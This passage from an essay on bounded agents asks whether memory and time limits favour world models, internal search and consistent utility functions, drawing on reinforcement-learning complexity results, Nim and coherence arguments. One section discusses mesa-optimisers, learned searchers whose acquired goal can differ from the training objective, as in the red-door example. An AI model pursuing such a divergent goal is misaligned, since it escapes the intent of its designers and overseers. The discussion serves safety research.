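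The robot with the map also needs a short program to search for routes, and it must run that program for every trip. A shortage of memory therefore favours the map, while a shortage of run time favours the stored policies. A robot with only one destination has no reason to store the map in either case, which fits the finding of Harwood and colleagues that the optimal policy for a single reward reveals little about the environment.

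John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, made a similar argument about search in 2022. A general-purpose search procedure takes a goal and returns a plan, so an agent can use the same procedure for all the subgoals of a large problem. The agent can also reuse rules of thumb that depend on the environment and not on the goal. In the town, for example, straight-line distance helps to rule out bad routes to any destination. The saving again comes from memory, and it depends on the agent facing many different goals.

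An agent may also need a model because its situations vary, even if its task stays the same. Thane Ruthenis argues this in *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*. He assumes that actions that work well in one situation tend to work well in similar ones. An agent can then fill its memory with situations spread as widely as possible, each paired with a good action, and copy the action from the closest match. This works as long as some stored situation is close enough to the new one.

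The number of situations an agent must store grows quickly with the number of features in which they differ. If each stored action works across a fifth of the range of every feature, the agent needs 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 of them to cover six independent features and about 95 trillion to cover 20. Once memory is too small, most new situations lie too far from any stored one for its action to work. Ruthenis proposes that training would then divide the agent into two parts, one that works out the probable state of the environment from observations and one that computes a response to that state.

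This doesn't establish a world model in the sense used here, because the first part only estimates the current state. A doctor's assistant could infer a patient's disease from the symptoms and then apply a fixed rule for treating it, without knowing how the treatment changes the disease. Establishing a full model requires the further assumption that the right response varies too much for a fixed rule. Ruthenis considers world-modelling a strong consequence of his assumptions but says that "the same cannot be said for goal-driven search", because the second part might produce its response more like a calculator.

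### Models that leave things out

If memory and time are scarce, an agent may do best with a model that covers only part of its environment. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, give a formula for choosing what to include. The agent has a list of cause-and-effect relationships, such as "walking into the couch stops me". It picks a subset *c*, makes the best plan it can as if nothing else existed, and then carries out that plan in the real environment. The value of the subset is

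value(c) = real utility of the plan − number of relationships in c.

Suppose that a person has to cross a maze with seven obstacles, and loses one point for each step and one for each obstacle included in their plan. If they ignore all the obstacles, they run into one and take 14 steps, for a value of −14. Planning around that obstacle alone reduces the trip to ten steps, for a value of −11. The other six are not in the way, so a complete model with all seven also leads to ten steps, but its value is −17, which is worse than ignoring every obstacle.

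Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify in this way. They had 161 people each navigate twelve on-screen mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The model predicted the ratings well. On a scale from 0 to 1, an obstacle's rating rose by 0.133 for each standard deviation in the model's probability that people would include it. The effect was 0.115 when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving, which forced them to plan the whole route first.

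To check that people weren't simply remembering the obstacles they passed, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best one. In one experiment, 78 people saw two obstacles after each maze and had to say which one had been in it. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they were. The researchers also fitted the answers using the model together with ten rival explanations, including visual cues and standard search methods. Leaving out the model worsened the fit more than leaving out any of the rivals.

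These experiments show that people who plan leave out details that don't help them, but not that planning is better than using stored answers, because every maze was new and nobody could have stored an answer to it. Ho and colleagues also don't explain how people find the right subset of obstacles. Seven obstacles have 128 subsets, and planning with each would take far more work than planning once with all seven. Simplifying therefore saves computation only if the agent has a quick way to recognise what matters.

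Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward, has a precise account of what a partial model can omit. It comes from Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many planning methods repeatedly apply a formula called a Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state from the immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow:

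new value of s = Σ π(a|s) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) · v(s′) ].

Here π is a policy, r the reward, p the transition probabilities, v the current estimate of each state's value, and γ a discount for delay. The outer sum is over actions and the inner sum is over next states. Given a set of policies and a set of functions v, a model is value-equivalent to the environment if it produces the same updates as the environment for every policy and every v in those sets.

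A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about what will happen. Suppose an action leads to state A with probability ¼, B with ½ and C with ¼. These states are worth 0, 4 and 8, so the action's average value is 4. A model in which the action always leads to B also gives 4, so an agent that uses it loses nothing. If the task changes and C becomes worth 20, the true average rises to 7, but the model still gives 4.

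Adding policies and value functions to the sets can only reduce the number of models that pass. An agent with one task can therefore use a very incomplete model, while an agent with many tasks needs one that matches the environment more closely. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) observes that older methods learn a model without regard to its purpose, so they may spend effort on irrelevant parts of the environment.

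This complicates the definition of a world model taken from Richens and colleagues, which requires roughly correct transition probabilities. The model that always predicts B would fail that test, even though an agent could use it to plan perfectly for its own task. So the best limited agent may plan with something that an observer looking for accurate probabilities would not recognise as a model of the environment.

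### Why a small model cannot predict everything

Even with the savings from a shared model, no short program can model every environment that has a short description. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves this for endless sequences of zeros and ones, measuring the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every next bit correctly. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least *n* minus a constant that does not depend on *n*.

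The proof is that, for any predictor, one can write a second program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. A 10,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence whose complexity is hardly more than 10,000 bits. A predictor has to be longer to learn all sequences up to a higher complexity. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* is enough to learn all sequences of complexity up to *n*, so the bound is nearly exact.

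Legg allows the predictor unlimited time and data, so this result is about program length. He notes that the same proof works for other resources. For example, a predictor with a fixed time per bit fails on some sequence that takes barely more time to generate.

The theorem concerns the worst case, in which a sequence contradicts one particular predictor at every step. A town's roads don't change in response to a robot's map, though an opponent in a game might behave more like such a sequence. Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts zero will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. A compact model can therefore work very well in environments that suit it, but a machine with little memory has to give up some generality.

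### When training produces a search

An agent needs some way to choose actions using its model. It might search for actions that score well on a goal, or it might use the model differently. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider when training will produce a program that searches. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it, so an agent that searches in this sense has an explicit goal. They call an optimiser produced by training a mesa-optimiser.

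Their first reason to expect one is that environments vary. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has a budget of P bits and must prepare the agent for N different kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its budget on tuning the policy for each task directly, in which case it has to divide the budget N ways. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure, which then contributes *x* bits to whichever task the agent faces. The best choice maximises

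(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x².

| Kinds of task (N) | Bits per task without search | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per task with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Search is almost worthless with 20 kinds of task, but with 200 it is best to spend the whole budget on building search. The scarce resource here is training computation. A limit on run time has the opposite effect, because it restricts how large *x* can be.

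Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is that tasks have nothing in common, which rules out heuristics that work for many tasks. If each heuristic served ten kinds of task, the 200 kinds would need only 20 policies, and the calculation would be the one in the first row. In practice, the value of search depends on how much tasks vary in ways that no shared heuristic captures.

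Their second reason is that search can compress a complicated policy. If a maze requires 5,000 left-or-right turns, a list of the turns takes 5,000 bits. A general program for finding paths could be shorter, and it would also solve every other maze. Training that favours short programs strongly enough might therefore produce a search program, even with only one maze.

But the shortest program may follow a rule instead of searching. If the maze has no loops, a program could apply the left-hand wall rule from the first section to a picture of the maze and output the moves. Pressure for short programs rules out the list of turns, but it doesn't determine whether the program searches or follows a rule.

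As with the robot's map, limits on program length and run time can have opposite effects. Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on description length to favour mesa-optimisers and penalties on run time to discourage them, because a fast program needs its heuristics worked out in advance. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem is ever a mesa-optimiser. A circuit has no loops, so each repetition of a search needs its own gates.

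Other features of the machine and its training matter too:

- Most training improves a program in small steps. Half of a search procedure may be no use at all, so training might never reach the complete one even if it would score best.
- A larger network can express more kinds of program, including searches. A smaller one puts more pressure on training to compress.
- A program that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a search.

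In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that developers spent far more computation on training most models than on running them, and that this would favour heuristics. They regarded chess and Go as exceptions, and expected that a network without a built-in tree search would plausibly have to learn something like one to play chess well. Some networks now play strong chess without external search, but their results alone don't show whether they have learned to search internally.

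### From search to one consistent goal

Even if limited agents do search, their goals may not be consistent. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives an agent enough structure to have coherent objectives, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The robot with the map, for example, searches for a route to whatever destination it receives, so its goal can change with every delivery. A map and a search procedure are worthwhile because the agent can reuse them for many goals, and that argument doesn't require the agent to rank all those goals on one scale.

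The goal an agent acquires may also differ from the score used to select it. In an example by Hubinger and colleagues, designers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both goals earn the same score in training, so the agent could learn whichever is easier to represent.

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued in 2023 that an agent's separate values may gradually become more unified. He calls this process value systematisation. The agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, a person who objects to lying, theft and violence might decide that they are all wrong because they cause harm. Ngo compares this with science, where researchers replace several narrow laws with one general theory. The change is driven by a preference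 for simplicity, either in the training process or in the agent's own reasoning. He recognises that a simpler value system may conflict with some of the values it replaces, so the agent has to trade simplicity against keeping its existing values.

For a bounded optimum, this trade-off depends on how often the conflicts occur. If a simpler goal leads to worse actions in common situations, it lowers the average score and is worth having only if the memory it frees can raise the score by more elsewhere. If the conflicts arise only in situations the agent almost never meets, simplifying barely lowers its score, but the scoring then provides hardly any evidence about which simple goal the agent will end up with.

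Compression favours consistent preferences to some extent. Suppose an agent has to choose between any two of 101 outcomes. There are 5,050 pairs, so an arbitrary list of choices takes 5,050 bits. If the choices are transitive, the agent can store a ranking instead, which takes about 530 bits. If an agent stores one number for each outcome and always picks the outcome with the higher number, its choices are automatically transitive.

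Yet some inconsistent preferences are even easier to store. For example, the outcomes could be numbered from 0 to 100 clockwise around a circle. Of any two outcomes, the agent prefers the one that is 1 to 50 places clockwise from the other. This rule fits in a line of code and settles every pair, but it is not transitive, because the agent prefers 40 to 0, 80 to 40, and 0 to 80. A shortage of memory would favour this rule over almost any ranking. The losing swaps described in the first section would cost such an agent money only if someone in its environment offered them.

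## When a model is cheaper than a stored policy

An agent that must compress what it knows can store a model, a compact policy or some of each, and the two views differ on which takes less space. For the delivery robot with one destination, the policy took less space. In other environments, the best policy is far more complicated than the environment's rules, even for an agent with a single task.

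Theorists compare the model and the policy by representation complexity, the size or depth of the smallest circuit or network that expresses a function. They often also include the value function, which gives the highest total reward an agent can still collect after taking a given action in a given state.

### Which problems count as hard

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, given a solution. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> settings, but a computer can check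 any one of them in far less than a second. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

Circuits give a finer measure. AC<sup>0</sup> is the class of functions that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can compute when the number of gates grows polynomially with the length of the input and the depth stays fixed. Such circuits can add two binary numbers, but they can't compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. A larger class, TC<sup>0</sup>, also allows gates that output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A neural network of polynomial size with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC<sup>0</sup>.

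The class P/poly extends P by allowing preparation. For each input length n, the program receives a stored advice string whose length is polynomial in n, and it must use the same string for every input of length n. Computing the advice may take any amount of time. A bounded optimum is similar, since its definition ignores the work of finding the program.

Nobody has settled whether P equals NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability that they differ at 96%. He gave this estimate a day after Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, the corresponding statement about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. An Oxford researcher quoted on those proofs in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) thinks P versus NP will still need new mathematical methods.

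Several more specific assumptions about hardness have recently proved false. The exponential-time hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Aaronson writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it, and that the news lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% before the VP result raised it again. The refutation doesn't imply that 3-SAT is in P, because a running time of 2<sup>n/log n</sup> would violate the hypothesis and still outgrow every polynomial. For 1,000 variables, this is about 2<sup>100</sup> steps.

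Two other assumptions concerned problems that are already in P. One was that no algorithm can search a list of n numbers for three that add up to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest route between every pair of n points takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted both in October, with algorithms whose running times have exponents slightly below 2 and 3, respectively. The results below on models and policies don't depend on any of the refuted assumptions.

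### Simple dynamics with a complicated policy

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) constructs an environment whose state is a number s between 0 and 1. The agent has two actions. Action 0 doubles s and drops any whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2<sup>−H</sup>, where H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The agent gets 1 point whenever s is at least ½, and a small penalty each time it takes action 1.

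The optimal policy is easiest to see with s written in binary. Doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, and s is at least ½ exactly when its first digit is 1. Action 1 incurs a fee now and, leaving aside carries, flips a digit that will reach the front H steps later. Suppose H is 4 and s is 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. With the discount that goes with H = 4, a point four steps away is worth 0.32 now, which is more than the fee of 0.21, so turning a 0 into a 1 is worthwhile. The optimal policy is to take action 1 whenever digit H + 1 of s is 0.

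That digit alternates very quickly as s increases. For H = 4 the policy switches between actions over 32 intervals, and for H = 20 over about two million. The dynamics need at most three straight pieces per action for any H. A network with one hidden layer of d neurons computes a function with at most d + 1 straight pieces, so it needs an enormous layer to represent the policy. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92% of the optimal reward still needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent one.

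Planning reduces what the agent has to store. Dong and colleagues show that if the agent uses its model to look k steps ahead and a stored value function to judge the states it reaches, a value function with 2<sup>H−k+1</sup> pieces is enough for perfect play. A simple planner compares about 2<sup>k</sup> action sequences to look that far ahead. For H = 20, the tradeoff is as follows.

| Steps of look-ahead | Pieces in the stored function | Sequences to compare |
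|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,097,152 | 1 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 32 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 64 | 32,768 |

Each extra step halves the memory and doubles the work.

However, the policy is only complicated for a shallow network that receives s as a quantity. A computer that stores s in binary can read digit H + 1 directly and act on it with one line of code. This program is simpler than the model and predicts nothing. The theorem is therefore about one kind of machine, though an important one, since many agents are neural networks.

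Environments without such a trick are better evidence. Dong and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 of them, each with a horizon of ten steps and dynamics of at most four pieces per action. Of these, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they used a second method, designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% of the environments had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

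In one of these environments, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the value function had about 40,000. A standard learning program that stores estimated values failed to get near the optimum, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million practice runs. Adding three steps of look-ahead to the learned values brought its performance close to optimal. But a network with fewer than a thousand hidden neurons could in principle express a policy with 765 pieces, so the program's failure shows that the values were hard to represent and good behaviour was hard to learn, not that the policy was too big to store.

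The gap did not clearly appear in more realistic tasks either. Dong and colleagues added four steps of look-ahead to agents controlling simulated robots and saw a large improvement on a humanoid, but little on simpler bodies. They also report finding no realistic environment in which a large enough network failed to match the best known performance. In several of those tasks, look-ahead sped up learning but made no difference once the agent had enough practice.

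### An environment built from 3-SAT

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, found a wider gap by hiding an NP-complete problem inside an environment. The state holds a 3-SAT formula with n clauses and up to n variables, a current setting of the variables, and a counter. All the variables start as false. An episode then runs like this:

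1. The agent either gives up, which guarantees half a point at the end, or decides to try.
2. If it tries, it sets the variables one at a time over the next n steps.
3. At the end it receives 1 point if its setting satisfies every clause, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the clauses are "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", "not x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃". The initial setting fails the first clause. An agent that tries and then sets x₁, x₂ and x₃ to false, true and false satisfies all three clauses and earns the full point. If one clause required x₁ to be true and another required it to be false, the agent should give up.

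A circuit of constant depth can express the model, because each action changes at most one variable and the counter, and the circuit can check all the clauses at once and then combine the results. But the best first action is to try for a solution if the formula has one and to give up if it doesn't, so a method that always finds this action would also solve 3-SAT. Computing the optimal policy is therefore NP-complete, and so is computing the optimal value. Feng and Zhong extend the construction to every NP-complete problem. They also prove that, unless TC<sup>0</sup> equals NP, neither a simple network nor a transformer (the type used in most language models) can express these policies with polynomial size and a fixed number of layers.

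The model here is tiny and the policy may be impossibly large, but the model is useful only to an agent with enough time to plan. A program that searches with the model is itself a way of computing the policy, so if no polynomial-time program can compute the policy, no polynomial-time planner can either. A planner that tests a billion settings per second would take about 40 trillion years to test every setting of 100 variables. Cleverer search does much better on many formulas, but if P ≠ NP it can't be fast on all of them. Exact maximisation of expected utility is then also intractable in general, because an agent that always took the best first action here would be solving 3-SAT.

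It is also uncertain whether the stored policy must be large. P ≠ NP would rule out a single fast program for formulas of every length, but a given machine deals only with formulas up to some length, and someone may have spent centuries preparing advice for it. Ruling out a compact stored policy in that case requires the stronger assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly. Most complexity theorists believe this, but as Feng and Zhong note, nobody knows whether polynomial-size circuits can solve NP-complete problems.

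Their theorem is about exact optima, whereas a bounded optimum only needs the best average score among the programs its machine can run. An agent that always gives up needs almost no circuitry and earns half a point every time, which is at least half the maximum on every formula. How much better a fast program can do depends on which formulas it is given. If they are random, with as many clauses as variables, nearly all have solutions, and a simple rule usually finds one. The rule finds a variable that appears only unnegated or only negated, sets it to satisfy the clauses that contain it, deletes those clauses and repeats. Andrei Broder, Alan Frieze and Eli Upfal proved in 1993 that this almost always works for long random formulas with up to about 1.6 clauses per variable. A fast program can therefore be nearly optimal in this environment, even though computing the optimal policy is NP-complete.

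If the formulas instead encode hard problems such as breaking a cipher, neither the quick rule nor the planner does well. Planning has a clear advantage only on formulas between these extremes, which are too irregular for a quick rule but small enough to search in the time available.

### When actions are easier than values

Suppose a room has n lamps, every action toggles two of them, and the agent earns a point for each step on which all the lamps are off. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) uses an environment with this structure. The agent can reach the reward only if it starts with an even number of lamps on, so the value function depends on parity. Parity cannot be computed by constant-depth circuits of polynomial size, the class called AC<sup>0</sup>. Such circuits can compute the model, because each action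 changes only two lamps.

The policy is easy too. The agent can switch off any two lamps that are on and repeat. If the number of lamps that are on is odd, nothing it does will earn a point, so this rule is as good as any other, and the agent never has to work out whether the number is odd or even.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader class of environments. The state consists of a counter and a string of bits, and the agent must turn the string into a target string. At each step it either flips the bit that the counter points to or advances the counter. With seven bits, an episode lasts 15 steps. An agent that starts with three wrong bits needs seven steps to advance the counter and three to flip the bits, so it collects the reward on the remaining five. To compute this value in advance, the agent would have to count the wrong bits, which again takes more than a constant-depth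 circuit. But it can act well just by comparing the current bit with the target. In this class, a constant-depth circuit can therefore compute the policy as well as the model, but not the value function.

Feng and Zhong point out that even this separation disappears for neural networks, because a network with a fixed number of layers can count well enough to compute these values. They give another class in which the separation remains. The agent receives a circuit whose gates have unknown values, and each action computes the value of one gate, if its inputs are already known. The agent earns a point if the final gate's value is 1. The best policy is to work through the gates in order, which is as easy to express as the model. Predicting whether the agent will earn the point requires evaluating the whole circuit. This takes polynomial time, but most theorists believe that doing many steps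 in parallel can't speed it up much, so a shallow network probably can't do it.

Feng and Zhong prove that in any environment with a modest number of actions, values are never much easier to express than the best policy, because an agent that knows the value of every action can pick the highest. There is no such general ordering between models and policies. The policy is far harder to express than the model in the 3-SAT environment, while both are easy to express in the circuit environment.

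Both teams also measured how well networks fit these functions in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with robots such as a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Zhu and colleagues trained an agent in each of five environments and recorded what it did. They then trained small networks to reproduce the transitions, the rewards and the agent's estimated values. In every environment, networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons had much larger errors for values than for transitions or rewards. Values still had the largest error when the networks had one to three hidden layers and up to 128 neurons per layer. The team didn't measure how hard the policy was to fit.

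Feng and Zhong trained networks of different sizes to fit transitions, rewards, policies and values in four robot-control environments, with up to 300,000 recorded steps and five runs for each size. Errors were largest for values, smaller for policies, and smallest for transitions and rewards. This is the most direct evidence that a model is often easier to represent than a policy, but it has two weaknesses. First, a robot's next position is usually close to its current one, so a network can predict it fairly well by nearly copying its input, which doesn't work for the policy. Second, the policy they tried to fit came from a trained network, so a network of that size can express it. The experiment therefore can't show that good control of these robots needs a policy too large to store.

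### When the model is the larger of the two

Dong and colleagues add in a footnote that a policy can also be simpler than a model, because part of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict and have no effect on the reward. For example, a robot that carries trays across a courtyard may pass a fountain in view of its camera. A full model of what the robot will observe next has to include every splash, while the policy only has to steer it round the basin.

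Feng and Zhong also mention environments with complicated dynamics and no reward, but say these may be pathological. The case with no reward is artificial, but the fountain example is realistic, because most of what a camera records in an ordinary street makes no difference to any one task. An accurate model of such an environment would be much larger than a good policy, and an agent with limited memory would have to leave out the irrelevant parts.

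A value-equivalent model, described in the previous section, can omit them, and in the courtyard it might be about as small as the policy. Whether a model is smaller than a policy therefore depends on the kind of model.

### Less time, longer programs

The table for H = 20 showed memory replacing work. Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind defines a general measure of this in *From Grind to Grasp*, called work-bounded complexity. It is the length of the shortest input that lets a given system reach a target within w units of work:

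K(w) = min { length of p : the system, given p, reaches the target with work at most w }.

A larger computing budget never lengthens the input a machine needs, but a smaller one may. In the paper's example, a machine searches for a secret n-bit string by testing candidates, and each hint reveals the next bit. If the string is the last one the machine would try, it needs K(w) = n − log₂ w hints, rounded up to a whole number, where w is the number of tests it has time for. For a 20-bit string, a machine with time for one test needs all 20 bits. With time for 1,024 tests it needs ten, and with time for about a million it needs none.

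Chess endgames are another example. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the result of every position with seven pieces, so the complete table of results has a short description. But generating the table takes a vast amount of computation, so a program that must answer at once has to store at least some of it. If run time is scarce, the best program may therefore be much longer than the model that determines its answers. Whether a particular answer is worth storing still depends on how often the position comes up, as in the break-even calculation for stored answers.

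Less time doesn't always require a longer program, though. *From Grind to Grasp* also describes a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it doesn't. A direct simulation needs 524,800 updates to find the state of one cell after 1,024 steps. But because 1,024 is a power of two, the contributions of all the original cells cancel except those of the cell itself and the one 1,024 places to its right. The answer is 1 if those two cells differed at the start and 0 if they didn't.

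The short program that uses this fact is also the fast one. It stores no past results and simulates nothing. The paper separately counts the work of discovering the shortcut.

### The dispute over universal plans

In the 1980s, AI researchers argued about the size of stored policies. Marcus Schoppers proposed in 1987 that robots should use universal plans, in which a planner works out a reaction to every possible situation in advance. The robot only has to recognise its situation and react. Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*, where he argued that such plans grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment.

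Clever encoding can't avoid this in general, because there are far more possible plans than short descriptions. Suppose a robot has 20 yes-or-no sensors and two possible actions. It can be in 2<sup>20</sup> situations, or about a million, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> different plans. Describing a circuit with 1,000 gates takes about 22,000 bits, since each gate needs about 22 bits to specify its type and where its two inputs come from. Circuits of this size can therefore implement at most 2<sup>22,000</sup> plans, fewer than one in every 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. For circuits of the same size, the proportion shrinks with every added sensor.

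David Chapman answered the same year with *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Ginsberg had posed a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", and Chapman described a program, Blockhead, that solved it by reacting. Its visual system marked the few blocks that mattered at each moment, and its reactions referred to the marked blocks instead of listing every arrangement. Schoppers defended universal plans as caches, which keep the results of earlier planning for later use.

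Ginsberg was right about almost all of the 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible plans, but a robot needs only one that works well in a real environment, and that plan isn't picked at random. Chapman's example shows that a useful plan can be regular enough to fit in a small program, though one puzzle doesn't show how often this happens.

The same count applies to models. A model of the robot's environment must specify the next situation for every situation and action, so there are even more possible models than plans. Almost all of them are too irregular to compress, so counting gives no general reason to prefer models to policies. The argument for models must also assume that real environments follow short rules while the best ways of acting in them do not. This is true of the 3-SAT environment and, as far as anyone knows, of chess.

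### A rule for Nim

In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 20 heaps of up to 31 objects, each heap can have 32 sizes, including zero, so there are 32<sup>20</sup> = 2<sup>100</sup> positions, and a table of the best move in each would need about 10<sup>30</sup> entries. Searching to the end of the game is also infeasible, because a player may have up to 620 moves to choose from and the game can last for hundreds of turns.

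The table can be smaller if the program uses regularities in the game. The order of the heaps makes no difference, so the program can sort them first, which leaves about 78 trillion positions. Two equal heaps cancel out, because a player can answer any move in one by making the same move in the other. If the program also removes equal pairs, about two billion positions remain, and a table of these would fit on a laptop.

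In 1901, Charles Bouton published a rule for playing Nim that needs no table. The player writes each heap size in binary and combines them with exclusive-or, which puts a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of ones and a 0 in the others. If the result is zero, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, combining the result with the size of at least one heap in the same way gives a number smaller than that heap, and reducing the heap to that number is a winning move.

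For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 the calculation is

011 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 010,

which is 2. Combining 2 with each heap in turn gives 1, 6 and 7. Only the first is smaller than the heap it came from, so the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1. The heaps are then 1, 4 and 5, which combine to zero. If the opponent now cuts the 5 to 2, the result is 7. The player answers by reducing the 4 to 3, leaving heaps of 1, 3 and 2, which again combine to zero.

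The rule works because any move changes exactly one heap, so a move from a position with result zero always makes the result non-zero. A player facing a non-zero result can always make it zero. The empty table has a result of zero, so the player who keeps making the result zero takes the last object. Bouton had to reason about moves and replies to prove this, but a program can apply the rule without predicting the opponent's reply or comparing the outcomes of different moves. With 20 heaps, it does about 40 small operations per turn.

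A gap in representation complexity between a model and a policy matters to a limited agent only if the policy requires more computation than the agent's machine can do. Nim would count as a game whose model is simpler than its policy if complexity is measured by constant-depth circuits. Suppose there is one heap of 2 and any number of heaps of 1. The winning move leaves an even number of heaps of 1, so the player must reduce the 2 to 1 if the number of other heaps is odd and to nothing if it is even. Choosing correctly requires computing parity, which is not in AC<sup>0</sup>, although the rules of the game are. But a laptop can compute the parity of 20 heaps in well under a microsecond.

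A machine can therefore play Nim perfectly even if it has too little memory for the table and too little time for the search. The program that does this is shorter than any planner for the game, and a model of the game would not improve its play from a winning position.

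## Whether the best tractable choices fit a utility function

Bouton's rule for Nim wins whenever winning is possible, so its choices fit a utility function that ranks winning above losing. In harder tasks, even the best program a machine can run falls short of the maximum score. The program's choices might still maximise the expected value of some other utility function, or they might fit none.

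### The coherence argument

Many writers on AI safety expect advanced agents to have coherent preferences. They argue that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The standard example is an agent that pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what it had at the start. These writers expect advanced agents to avoid dominated strategies, and so conclude that such agents will choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

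The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that none of the theorems usually cited for the premise proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect a set of axioms to a utility function but do not mention dominated strategies. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change this. (If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.) Such an agent might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But it can protect itself by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley argues that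 this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades.

The policy requires computation, because the agent has to remember what it turned down and work out which trades lie ahead. For a limited agent, the premise also has to cover only alternatives it could compute, because the agent can't improve by switching to a dominating strategy that no program could find in time.

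Saying that an agent only behaves as if it were maximising expected utility does not remove the computational difficulty. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2019) point out in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that an agent whose choices always match the answers to an intractable problem has solved that problem, whatever method it used. They also doubt that people have complete preferences over large sets of options. A shopper can form 1,024 bundles from ten goods, and so has 523,776 pairs to compare. A short formula could determine the preference in every pair, but finding the best bundle may still be hard.

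### Many decisions at once

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) works out what this difficulty implies for coherent agents. The agent faces *n* decisions at once, such as which version of each of *n* assets to hold. A menu lists the options for each decision, and the agent may combine them freely. Camara calls these product menus. Every option is a lottery, and the lotteries can be correlated because they all depend on the same random events. The agent must also be able to choose between any two complete lotteries.

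A menu with two options for each of 100 decisions lists 200 options but allows 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is too many for an agent to compare.

Camara calls a choice rule rational if it maximises the expected value of a single continuous utility function on every menu. This is what "coherent" means here. The function need not be the one the agent or its designer cares about. A rule is tractable if a program can carry it out on every menu in polynomial time. A weaker version of the tractability axiom also allows the program an advice string of polynomial length, as in the class P/poly.

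The axiom restricts the whole rule rather than any single choice. A program can choose perfectly from any finite list of menus by memorising the answers, but it must also have a fast way of choosing from all the others.

### Making each decision separately

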